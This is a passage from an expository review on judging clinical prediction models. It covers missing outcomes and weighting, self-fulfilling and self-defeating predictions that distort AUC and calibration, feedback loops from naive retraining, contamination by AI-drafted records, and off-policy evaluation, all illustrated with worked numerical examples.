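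**Weighting** uses the patients who returned to represent similar patients who did not. If a patient's probability of having a recorded outcome is *p*, the analyst counts that patient 1/*p* times. Suppose 500 patients live near the clinic and 500 live far away:

| | Recovered | Returned | Recoveries on record | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 200 of 500 | 80% | 160 of 400 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 200 |
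| Far | 400 of 500 | 40% | 160 of 200 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 400 |
| All | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 320 of 600 (53%) | | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Weighting works here because, among patients at the same distance, those who recovered were as likely to return as those who did not. In the first example, patients stayed away because they had recovered, so weighting by distance, age or any other feature unrelated to recovery would leave the estimate at 48%. For the same reason, weighting can help with the pregnant women who were referred elsewhere, if the record includes their illness, but not with miscarriages at home.

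Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being observed. If doctors test only patients above a fixed risk score, patients below it have zero probability of being observed, and no weight can compensate for this. Chang and Wiens propose instead estimating the probability of disease in each untested patient and retraining the model on those estimates. This method is meant to work better than weighting when the chance of a test is low, but they acknowledge that it also learns nothing about patients who have no chance of being tested.

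Analysts rarely know every reason why patients are missing. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) calculate an upper limit on a model's error. They weight patients by the factors they know for the whole population, such as age, and assume the least favourable values for the others. In tests on American health data with simulated selection, the limit held in 97% of tasks. Ordinary weighting gave a figure at least as high as the true error, within a small tolerance, in 82%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because ordinary weighting is meant to estimate the true error, not an upper limit. Still, a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model developed elsewhere may well prefer an upper limit. The method can fail if the sample is small or contains very few patients of some kinds.

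**Linkage to registries** can recover outcomes without contacting anyone. If a death registry showed that 40 of the 380 missing patients had died, the upper bound on recovery would fall from 68% to 64%. When the outcome is death, the registry may supply nearly all the missing data. The analyst has to assume that anyone not in the registry is alive, which is wrong for patients who died abroad or whose identifiers don't match their death record. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and the link fails for ten of those deaths, mortality appears to be 9% instead of 10%. Failed links could bias a comparison of two treatments if they are more common in one group, for instance because it includes more migrants.

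Cancer registries can help identify cancers that screening missed. A woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't get a biopsy, so doctors find a missed cancer only later, perhaps at another hospital. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies with about a million screens, found that screening detected about as many cancers with AI as without it. To learn how many cancers each method missed, researchers would also need to look for later diagnoses, for example in a registry.

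No telephone call or registry can show whether a patient would have woken up if doctors had continued life support. Shen and colleagues think the assumptions behind weighting are hard to justify here, because the decision to stop depends on the same prognosis that the model is meant to support, and perhaps on things seen only at the bedside. Instead, they had three to five clinicians independently estimate each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for patients with unknown outcomes, a difference that an ordinary evaluation would have missed. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. This doesn't settle which model is better, because the experts may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop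 treatment.

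## Recommendations that change the outcomes used to judge them

A hospital could follow up every patient and still misjudge its software, because the software's advice may have changed how those patients fared. This effect is called performativity. A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning that a patient will soon be readmitted may lead staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps her well. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicted that the patient would die, after which the patient dies.

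An ordinary test measures a model's average error on data that stay the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, defined performative risk as the average error on data that the model has helped to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*z*; θ) ], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, *z* for a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ for the model's error on that patient. D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes once the model is in use, so it depends on the model. Performative risk can be low even when patients do badly. For example, if a model predicts certain death and doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, the patient dies and the model's error is zero.

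### A warning that prevents septic shock

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts whether a ward patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high score can give fluids and hydrocortisone immediately. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

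Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients and a 5% risk for another 400. Both figures are correct for the care given before the hospital installed the model, when nobody got early treatment. Doctors now treat the 100 high-risk patients early, which halves their risk. That group has 20 events instead of 40, and the low-risk group still has 20. The share of warnings followed by an event falls from 40% to 20% because the 20 patients who benefited count as false alarms, and the AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.66.

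A better treatment would make the model look even worse. If early treatment had prevented all 40 events, every remaining event would have been in a patient with a low score, and the AUC would have been 0.40, which is below chance.

One response is to change what the model has to match. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) assesses calibration against *Y*⁰, the potential outcome without treatment. It defines a model as counterfactually well calibrated if

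E[ *Y*⁰ − *ŝ* | *Z* = *z* ] = 0

for every group of patients *z*, where *ŝ* is the predicted risk. In the high-risk group, *Y*⁰ averages 0.4 and the difference is zero. The recorded outcomes average 0.2, so using them in place of *Y*⁰ gives −0.2. The difficulty is that nobody observes *Y*⁰ for a patient who got the treatment.

### How performativity differs from confounding

Confounding distorts comparisons between treated and untreated patients and can occur without any software, as in the asthma case. Performativity changes the outcomes themselves and distorts comparisons between predictions and outcomes.

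Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a coin toss decides which 50 of the 100 high-risk sepsis patients get early treatment, and there are 10 events among the treated patients and 20 among the others. The comparison is not confounded and correctly shows that treatment halves the risk. But the model predicted 40 events among the 100 patients and only 30 occurred, so it still seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital instead hides the predictions from doctors, the model cannot affect outcomes. Doctors still treat the patients who look sickest, however, so a comparison of treated and untreated patients is confounded.

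The terminology can obscure this difference. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call treatments that doctors give in response to a prediction "confounding medical interventions". But a confounder influences who gets treated, whereas here the treatment is how the prediction influences the outcome. Both problems arise when an analyst estimates how patients would have fared without the model, because this requires an estimate of the treatment's effect, which confounding can bias.

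### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

As in the radiotherapy case described earlier, a survival model can produce a self-fulfilling prediction when it steers treatment away from the fast-growing tumours that respond better to it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gave palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. To spare some patients the side effects, the centre now treats only those with slow-growing tumours, whose predicted six-month survival is better.

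The example has no figures, so the ones below are invented. There are 100 patients in each group.

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Survivors when all got it | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 65% | 70 | 70 |

Survival in the fast group halves, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. It rises because the model had already ranked the fast group lower, and more of that group now die.

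The centre could instead have given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. It would have treated the same number of people, and 105 of the 200 would have survived rather than 90, but the AUC would have been 0.63. A centre that chose between these two policies by AUC would pick the one with 15 more deaths.

Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, is denied ECMO, and dies. If ECMO later became good enough to save such patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it.

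Shortages can produce the same effect in less serious conditions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, published in April 2025, the surgeon Ewen Harrison describes a hospital that predicts recovery after knee replacement. It has too few physiotherapists, so it reserves intensive rehabilitation for patients it expects to recover well. The others get fewer sessions and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

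A prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a 2024 article, separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a model predicted death, and the patient would have died anyway. The prediction was right, but doctors can't tell from the record whether the patient would have survived on life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this concern about judgments that further treatment is futile, since a death after withdrawal seems to prove the judgment right.

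### When a rise in AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out when such harm can occur without lowering the AUC. In their set-up, patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast, and doctors treat those whose predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if either group of patients does worse than before. By this definition, a self-fulfilling model can also be beneficial.

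The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- before the model, either everyone got the treatment or no one did;
- with the model, one group gets it and the other doesn't;
- the share of patients in each group stays the same.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, a "non-trivial subset" of models is both self-fulfilling and harmful. Two more precise results support it. The first is that, if neither outcome is certain in either group, the AUC cannot fall when the treatment makes the predicted outcome at least as likely in both groups, and must fall when the treatment makes that outcome less likely in both. The second is that harm occurs exactly when the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so a high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm.

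Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC shows what happened to that group:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

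The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. Patients with slow-growing tumours got the same treatment before and after, so the AUC could rise only if patients with fast-growing tumours did worse. The septic shock example belongs in the bottom row, where a falling AUC means patients benefited.

This kind of harm does not require extreme conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for a range of plausible treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harm could occur even when the treatment's effect did not differ strongly between the groups.

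The assumption about earlier treatment is much more restrictive, because doctors have usually been treating some patients of each kind. Suppose a centre has 200 patients with fast-growing tumours and 200 with slow-growing ones, and used to give radiotherapy to a random half of each group. It now treats all the slow-growing tumours and none of the fast-growing ones. Two different sets of treatment effects would give almost the same AUCs:

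| | Fast: survival treated / untreated | Slow: survival treated / untreated | AUC before and after | Survivors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy helps the fast group more | 40% / 20% | 70% / 65% | 0.69, then 0.75 | 195, then 180 |
| Radiotherapy helps the slow group more | 32% / 28% | 77% / 58% | 0.69, then 0.75 | 195, then 210 |

The same rise in AUC can therefore accompany 15 more deaths or 15 fewer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies like this one, and features with more than two values, to future work. They recommend their table only for checking whether a model that a hospital introduced without a proper evaluation has done harm.

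### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have detected a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. The paper's second main result is that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after doctors use it to decide who gets treated if and only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or the change does not affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

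That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. Suppose radiotherapy had no effect on the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours. Withdrawing it would leave their survival at 40% and the model perfectly calibrated. It would also spare 100 people the side effects, which was the centre's aim.

A loss of calibration also does not show whether patients benefited or were harmed. In both the septic shock and the radiotherapy examples, the model predicted 40% and the recorded rate was 20%, but 20 people avoided shock in the first example and 20 more people died in the second.

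### Does continued accuracy show that a model helps?

Suppose a hospital's model had an AUC of 0.75 before deployment and still has that AUC a year later. The hospital concludes that the model is still accurate and therefore benefits patients.

This reasoning assumes the two figures measure the same thing. The earlier AUC is based on how patients fared under the old treatment decisions, and the later one on how they fared under decisions the model influenced. The model could have become worse at ranking patients while its advice pushed the groups' outcomes further apart, leaving the AUC unchanged.

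The hospital also assumes that harm would have lowered the AUC, which the radiotherapy example disproves. Even if the model harmed nobody, it may not have helped anyone, because the AUC would also stay at 0.75 if doctors ignored the model. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that unchanged performance may mean a model has no effect and reinforces existing practice.

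The most plausible assumption is that doctors make better decisions when they have accurate information, but it does not always hold. The radiotherapy model gave accurate information, and the centre used it to withhold treatment from the patients who would have gained most. The assumption is reasonable for cholesterol-lowering drugs, which van Amsterdam and colleagues expect to help everyone, especially people at high cardiovascular risk. The evidence for that comes from studies of the drugs, and a model's AUC adds nothing to it.

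The outside experts who commented on the paper generally agreed with its argument but saw limits to where it applies. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology noted that more complex scenarios still need study. Simpson said that the NHS did not widely use such outcome-prediction models at the time. He also thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic software, where doctors would probably decide on treatment through existing processes. This seems right for software that looks for an existing tumour, since its prediction cannot create or remove the tumour. Even if the problem arises less often for these reasons, a model's continued accuracy is still not good evidence of benefit where its predictions guide treatment.

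### Mistaking success for decay

Hospitals monitor models because accuracy can decline for reasons unrelated to the model's effect on care, such as an ageing population. If the AUC falls, the monitoring team may update the model or switch it off. Either response could harm patients if the AUC fell because doctors acted on the model's warnings and prevented the predicted events.

Ansari and colleagues simulated this with a published model whose true AUC was 0.86. When the model flagged an untreated patient, the simulation added treatment with a chosen probability. If that patient had originally had the bad outcome, the added treatment prevented it with a second chosen probability. As both probabilities approached 100%, the AUC fell to 0.24, although the model's scores had not changed. A real decline would probably be smaller, because the AUC falls that far only when every flagged patient is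 treated and every treatment works. The team first presented the result in NEJM AI in 2025.

In a second simulation, with a million patients, a modest change in treatment also made the model look worse than it was. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the share of events that the model had flagged appeared about 40% lower than its true value, and the share of warnings that were correct appeared about 65% lower. These figures are also towards the high end because the simulated treatment was very effective.

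Using the model does not affect the share of unflagged patients who remain free of the event, provided the model influences doctors only through its warnings. In the septic shock example, this share is 95% with or without the model. It would change if doctors treated the absence of a warning as a reason to give less care.

Alarms may already be changing what staff do in real hospitals. In Bern, Noori and colleagues found laboratory testing in 74% of the four-hour periods after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. They note that this does not show that the alarms caused the extra testing, and patients who set off alarms may have needed more tests anyway. If the alarms prompt tests, they also affect BEACON's later predictions, which depend partly on how recent the laboratory results are.

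Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment may partly explain poor results such as those in a 2021 validation of a widely used sepsis model. This is possible, but the vendor of a bad model could offer the same explanation, so a hospital should check it against the treatment records. Suppose a model predicts 40 events among 100 patients and 20 occur. If only 10 patients got extra treatment because of the warnings, that treatment can have prevented at most 10 events. The remaining shortfall of at least 10 must be due to chance, an overestimate by the model or some other change in care.

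If 90 of them got extra treatment, that treatment could plausibly explain why fewer patients had the outcome than the model predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that when clinicians closely follow a model's advice, an apparent loss of accuracy could be a reason to use the model more widely. But the hospital would record the same results if the treatment did nothing and the true risk was 20% all along. To tell which explanation is right, it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect or a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not see the warnings. If it lowers the scores to match the recorded outcomes, the next patient with a 40% risk without extra treatment will get a score of 20% and may not be treated in time.

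## Retraining on outcomes the system helped to produce

A hospital that lowers its septic shock scores to match the recorded outcomes is doing naive retraining, because it fits a new model to outcomes influenced by the old one without allowing for that influence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed a model that a hospital deploys once and never retrains. When a hospital does retrain, the altered outcomes also determine the next patients' scores.

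*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with flu vaccination. A high estimated risk persuades people to get vaccinated, and flu becomes rare. A new estimate based on those rare cases then suggests that nobody needs the vaccine. The same can happen with a single risk factor. Suppose a score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take high-scoring patients off it. If a developer fits a new score to the prescriptions recorded before the doctors acted and the admissions recorded afterwards, the drug will look safer than it is.

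### Two constructed cases

Suppose patients of one type have a 50% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Nobody gets the treatment before the model arrives, so the first version correctly gives these patients a score of 0.50. At clinic A, the chance of treatment equals the score. If the current score is *s*, the recorded event rate, which becomes the next score, is

0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s* = 0.5 − 0.4*s*.

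At clinic B, doctors treat everyone with a score above 0.20 and nobody else. Both clinics refit the model to the latest batch of records, and each batch is large enough that chance does not matter.

| Version | Clinic A: score | Clinic A: events that follow | Clinic B: score | Clinic B: events that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 35% | 0.50 | 10% |
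| 4 | 0.35 | 36% | 0.10 | 50% |
| Later | 0.36 | 36% | alternates | alternates |

Clinic A's score settles near 0.36, the event rate when doctors treat 36% of these patients. This differs from both the risk without treatment and the risk with it. The final version is perfectly calibrated, but patients do worse than they did under version 1, with 36 events per 100 instead of 30. At clinic B, each version fits the records it was trained on but mispredicts risk for the next patients. Events average 30 per 100, but would have stayed at 10 if the clinic had kept version 1.

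Liley and colleagues prove that these patterns are general. They assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, that intervention lowers risk, and that each version fits the latest records exactly and ignores older ones. Each new score is then a decreasing function of the previous one, with exactly one fixed point, a score that reproduces itself. If doctors respond weakly enough to changes in the score, the scores converge on that point. If the function's slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score is the fixed point.

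Clinic A's slope is −0.4, so each retraining moves the score to the other side of 0.36 and leaves it two-fifths as far from it. For these patients, the slope reaches −1 when the treatment rate rises by 2.5 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in score. The theorem requires smooth responses, so it doesn't quite cover Clinic B's sudden cut-off, which is an extreme case. But a clinic that phased treatment in steadily between scores of 0.10 and 0.30 would alternate as Clinic B does.

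The paper also gives an example in which predictions get worse from one version of the model to the next even though the developers' fitting method has improved. A hospital might therefore reject a sound method because of the data the developers had to use.

### A prediction that falls to zero

Scores alternate only if doctors respond to a high predicted risk with more treatment. When a poor prognosis leads them to withhold treatment, retraining makes the predicted prognosis even poorer. The model in the ECMO example predicted 9% survival for the transplant patient, just below the hospital's cut-off of 10%. Balcarcel and colleagues then imagine that the hospital retrains the model on five years of records in which such patients went without ECMO and died. The predicted survival falls to 0%.

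The new figure may be right for patients who don't get ECMO, but the hospital is using it to decide who should get ECMO. Retraining has also made the mistake harder to undo. Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% would have made these patients eligible again under the original model, but no cut-off above zero would do so under the new one.

### Simulations with hospital records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. When the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's outcome from survival to death, as if the prediction had led to palliative care instead of treatment. Each time they updated the model with the altered records, they reset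 its threshold to aim for a 20% false positive rate. When they tested the logistic regression model on other patients, whose outcomes they had not altered, the false positive rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed flat.

As a simplified example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with full treatment, and the model flags 180 of them (20%) as likely to die. If clinicians trust every flag and withhold full treatment, all 180 die and the records contain only 720 survivors. To flag 20% of these recorded survivors, the developer has to lower the threshold enough to flag 144 of them. The new version therefore flags 324 of every 900 patients who would survive with full treatment, or 36%, and the version after that flags 49%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

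If clinicians trust only half of the flags, the same calculation gives 28%, then 31%, and levels off at 33%. Lower trust also slowed the rise in the simulation. When the researchers made trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose, this helped with an XGBoost model but not with a random forest.

The size of the rise also depended on how the model was updated. Refitting it to all the data, including records from before deployment, gave one of the smallest rises. Making a single small adjustment based on the newest batch gave the largest, and refitting to the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Without feedback, random forest models updated yearly did better than one trained on 1996–97 data and never changed, but with feedback the unchanged model did better. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, which is fair, since it treated every false alarm that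 a clinician trusted as fatal.

Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues simulated the opposite situation in 2023, in which predictions help doctors prevent the outcome. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9–39% specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag. If the figures are percentage points, the retrained model would raise 90 to 390 more false alarms for every 1,000 survivors.

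Using one model also made another perform worse. A model for predicting death lost 8–15% specificity if developers built it after a model for acute kidney injury was in use, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%. A hospital retraining one model therefore needs to know which patients' care any of its models has influenced. Vaid recommended that health systems start tracking this promptly.

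There still seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of naive retraining on patient outcomes in a live system, so how much damage such retraining does in practice is unknown. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) uses past records from two American academic centres to simulate updates. Some updated models caught fewer of the patients who needed an alert, but the study could not show whether this would harm anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a radiology platform that retrains its model in near real time, but on scans labelled by radiologists rather than on patients' later outcomes.

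### Models that nobody updates

A locked model, which nobody changes after deployment, avoids naive retraining but can become inaccurate as practice changes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four locked systems in routine use for 18 to 24 months. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means high predictions are too high and low ones are too low.

| What the system predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope after month 6 |
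|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the sepsis system's first six months, the calibration slope fell to 0.86 while the AUC fell only to 0.79. Successful warnings could explain part of the decline, as in the septic shock example, and Kopanitsa did not measure their effect. But the decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. If those inputs are the cause, the hospital should fix its data supply before anyone retrains the model.

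Simulations also support regular retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared schedules using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where 0 is perfect. The score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a simulation in which retrained sepsis models outperformed static ones during the COVID-19 pandemic. Simulations that replay old records can show the benefits of retraining, but they miss the harm that Adam and colleagues modelled unless they also simulate doctors acting on the new scores.

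The studies also seem to disagree about which records to use. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that a model did best during the pandemic if developers updated it when a statistical test detected a change in the data. The best updates used only the previous 60 days of records. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, however, relying on recent records was one of the worst choices. Both findings can be right, because recent records are the best guide when practice has changed but are the most misleading when the model itself has changed the outcomes.

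### Continual, scheduled or no updating

Balcarcel and colleagues favour continual reassessment and adjustment, because even a model shown to help patients will not keep helping them as patients and treatments change. They also warn that frequent updates can introduce new biases and that there is little guidance on how to update models. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) wrote in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that most healthcare models at the time were static and needed periodic updates. They add that full retraining may do no better than recalibration, a simpler correction that rescales the model's existing scores.

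An example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows the danger of retraining automatically whenever performance drops. A model there flagged patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, clinicians typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one such case. In February 2021, the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun using the model for a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patient, the number was still about 22, so the model had not deteriorated.

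*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, recommends retraining only after staff have found the cause of a change. It also recommends thresholds that trigger a warning or a suspension, and a plan for returning to the previous version. Patients may get inaccurate scores during the investigation, so a hospital needs the power to suspend a model as well as to update it. Where regulators require an approved plan for updates, any update also has to follow that plan.

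The choice of data matters more than the retraining schedule. Clinic A would end up at 0.36 whether it retrained weekly or yearly, but weekly retraining would get it there within about a month. Locking the model would have been better for patients at both clinics, though only because the treatment's effect and the underlying risk never changed.

### Partial remedies

Without a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't get the system's advice, developers have to make do with imperfect corrections.

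**Discarding suspect labels** means leaving out records whose outcomes the model may have altered. Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every new record that the model had flagged. This came closest to the ideal of removing exactly the altered outcomes, which only the researchers could identify. Dropping a random selection of the surplus deaths worked nearly as well, but dropping the flagged patients the model was least confident about did worse. Part of the benefit may have had another cause, because dropping flagged records raised the AUC even when there was no feedback. The method also removes the high-risk patients developers most need to learn about. At clinic B, it would remove every patient treated under version 1.

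**Keeping data from before deployment** dampens the swings. Suppose clinic B refits its model to all the records it has collected, in equal batches. The scores are then 0.50, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.20. Doctors treat everyone under the first three versions and nobody under the fourth, because 0.20 is not above the cut-off. From then on, one batch in four goes untreated, instead of one in two. But old records go out of date. Liley and colleagues point out that if an older model no longer fits, it is hard to tell whether the disease and its care have changed or the model's advice has worked. Naive retraining amounts to assuming that the disease and its care have changed.

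**Modelling treatment explicitly** means estimating one risk with treatment and another without it. Under version 2 at clinic A, doctors treat 30 of every 100 patients. If the record shows which 30, the developer can recover both the 10% risk and the 50% risk, and further retraining leaves them unchanged. This is easy only because treatment at clinic A depends on the score alone, whereas real doctors treat the patients who look sickest. Ansari and colleagues warn that simply adding treatment as another input can make matters worse, because treatment often appears to raise the risk.

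Their alternative is to estimate separately how many extra treatments the model prompts and how much each one changes the outcome. In the septic shock example, 100 extra treatments each lowered the risk by 20 percentage points, preventing 20 events. Adding these to the 20 recorded events gives 40, the number the model predicted, so the hospital has no reason to update the model. The calculation requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. It applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

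Liley and colleagues also consider adding each new score to the old ones instead of replacing them. Doctors act on the old score first, then on a new score that estimates the remaining risk. Each score stays valid for the situation in which developers fitted it. In a simplified version of the model, however, when the process converges, interventions build up until every patient has almost the same risk, which could be very expensive. In other cases the scores become chaotic.

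### Training on records drafted by AI

Software can also distort future training data by writing the records. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites AI-written notes that included findings from examinations that never happened, or left out symptoms that mattered for safety. A developer who later takes a treatment model's inputs or outcomes from such notes will train it on those errors.

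He et al. tested the effects of training text models on other models' output. They first trained a model on real clinical records and had it write new ones. For each later generation, they started again from the original model, before its training on records, and trained it only on the previous generation's output, so that any decline came from the data. With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 in four generations. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report sounds reassuring despite a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%. Physicians who did not know the documents' source judged them clinically useless after two generations.

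Ordinary measures of text quality could miss the problem. When the team used a larger model on 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the vocabulary more than tripled, but most of the added words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became much rarer.

The experiment's design is harsher than hospital practice is likely to be, because no real records were added after the first generation and no clinician corrected the drafts. The models were also small, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The experiment shows how such a loop could erase rare findings, but not how fast this would happen in a hospital. Generating more synthetic text did not prevent the decline, but mixing in real records and filtering the synthetic ones for quality preserved much more of the variety.

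In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes automatically marking every AI-assisted entry and keeping a separate reserve of records that clinicians wrote without AI. Shih accepts that the harm to patients is still theoretical, and that the reserve would be smaller than the full record and could preserve old prejudices. Marking the entries still seems worthwhile, because developers can't reliably pick out unlabelled AI-drafted text later, and labelling it leaves them free to include it.

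## Estimating from the record what a different recommendation would have done

Before installing a retrained model or a new treatment rule, a hospital can test it on old records by off-policy evaluation. This estimates the policy value, which is the average outcome if the new policy had chosen every patient's treatment. The analyst takes the patients who happened to get the treatment the new policy would have chosen and weights them to resemble the whole group.

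### Weighting by propensity

The calculation has four steps:

1. State the new policy π exactly, so that it gives the probability of each treatment for every kind of patient.
2. Estimate each patient's propensity μ, here the probability that someone with the same recorded features *X* would get the treatment *A* that this patient got.
3. Divide the new policy's probability of that treatment by the propensity to get the evaluation weight introduced earlier.
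4. Multiply each outcome *Y* by its weight, add up the results and divide by the number of patients, *n*.

As a formula,

V(π) = (1/*n*) × Σ [ π(*Aᵢ* | *Xᵢ*) / μ(*Aᵢ* | *Xᵢ*) ] × *Yᵢ*.

In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, doctors gave a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The crude death rates were 25% with the drug and 16% without it. To estimate the death rate if everyone took the drug, the analyst gives a weight of 0 to untreated patients, 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 to treated severe patients and 1 / 0.2 = 5 to treated mild patients. The 240 deaths among treated severe patients then count as 300, and the 10 among treated mild patients count as 50, for a total of 350 deaths in 2,000 patients, or 17.5%. If nobody took the drug, the same method gives 400 deaths in severe cases and 100 in mild ones, or 25%. The difference between the two estimates, 7.5 percentage points, matches the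 drug's true benefit.

The same records can be used to evaluate a policy nobody has tried. Treating only the severe cases would lead to 300 deaths among the severe cases and 100 among the mild ones, or 20% of all patients. The doctors' actual decisions led to 410 deaths (20.5%), so this policy would save 10 lives, while treating everyone would save 60.

Now suppose nobody recorded severity. Half of all patients got the drug, so every estimated propensity is 0.5 and every weight is 2. The 250 deaths among treated patients count as 500, and the 160 among untreated patients count as 320. Dividing each by 2,000 gives estimated death rates of 25% and 16%, the same wrong answer as the crude comparison.

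### Overlap and effective sample size

Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment the new policy might choose. Where overlap is poor, a few patients get very large weights and the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

*n*(effective) = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

The weights of the 1,000 treated patients in the example sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to 6,250, so these patients count as 2,000² / 6,250 = 640 equally weighted patients. If doctors had instead treated 99% of severe cases and 1% of mild ones, the 1,000 treated patients would count as about 40. Only ten would be mild cases, each with a weight of 100, so a single death among them would raise the estimated death rate by five percentage points.

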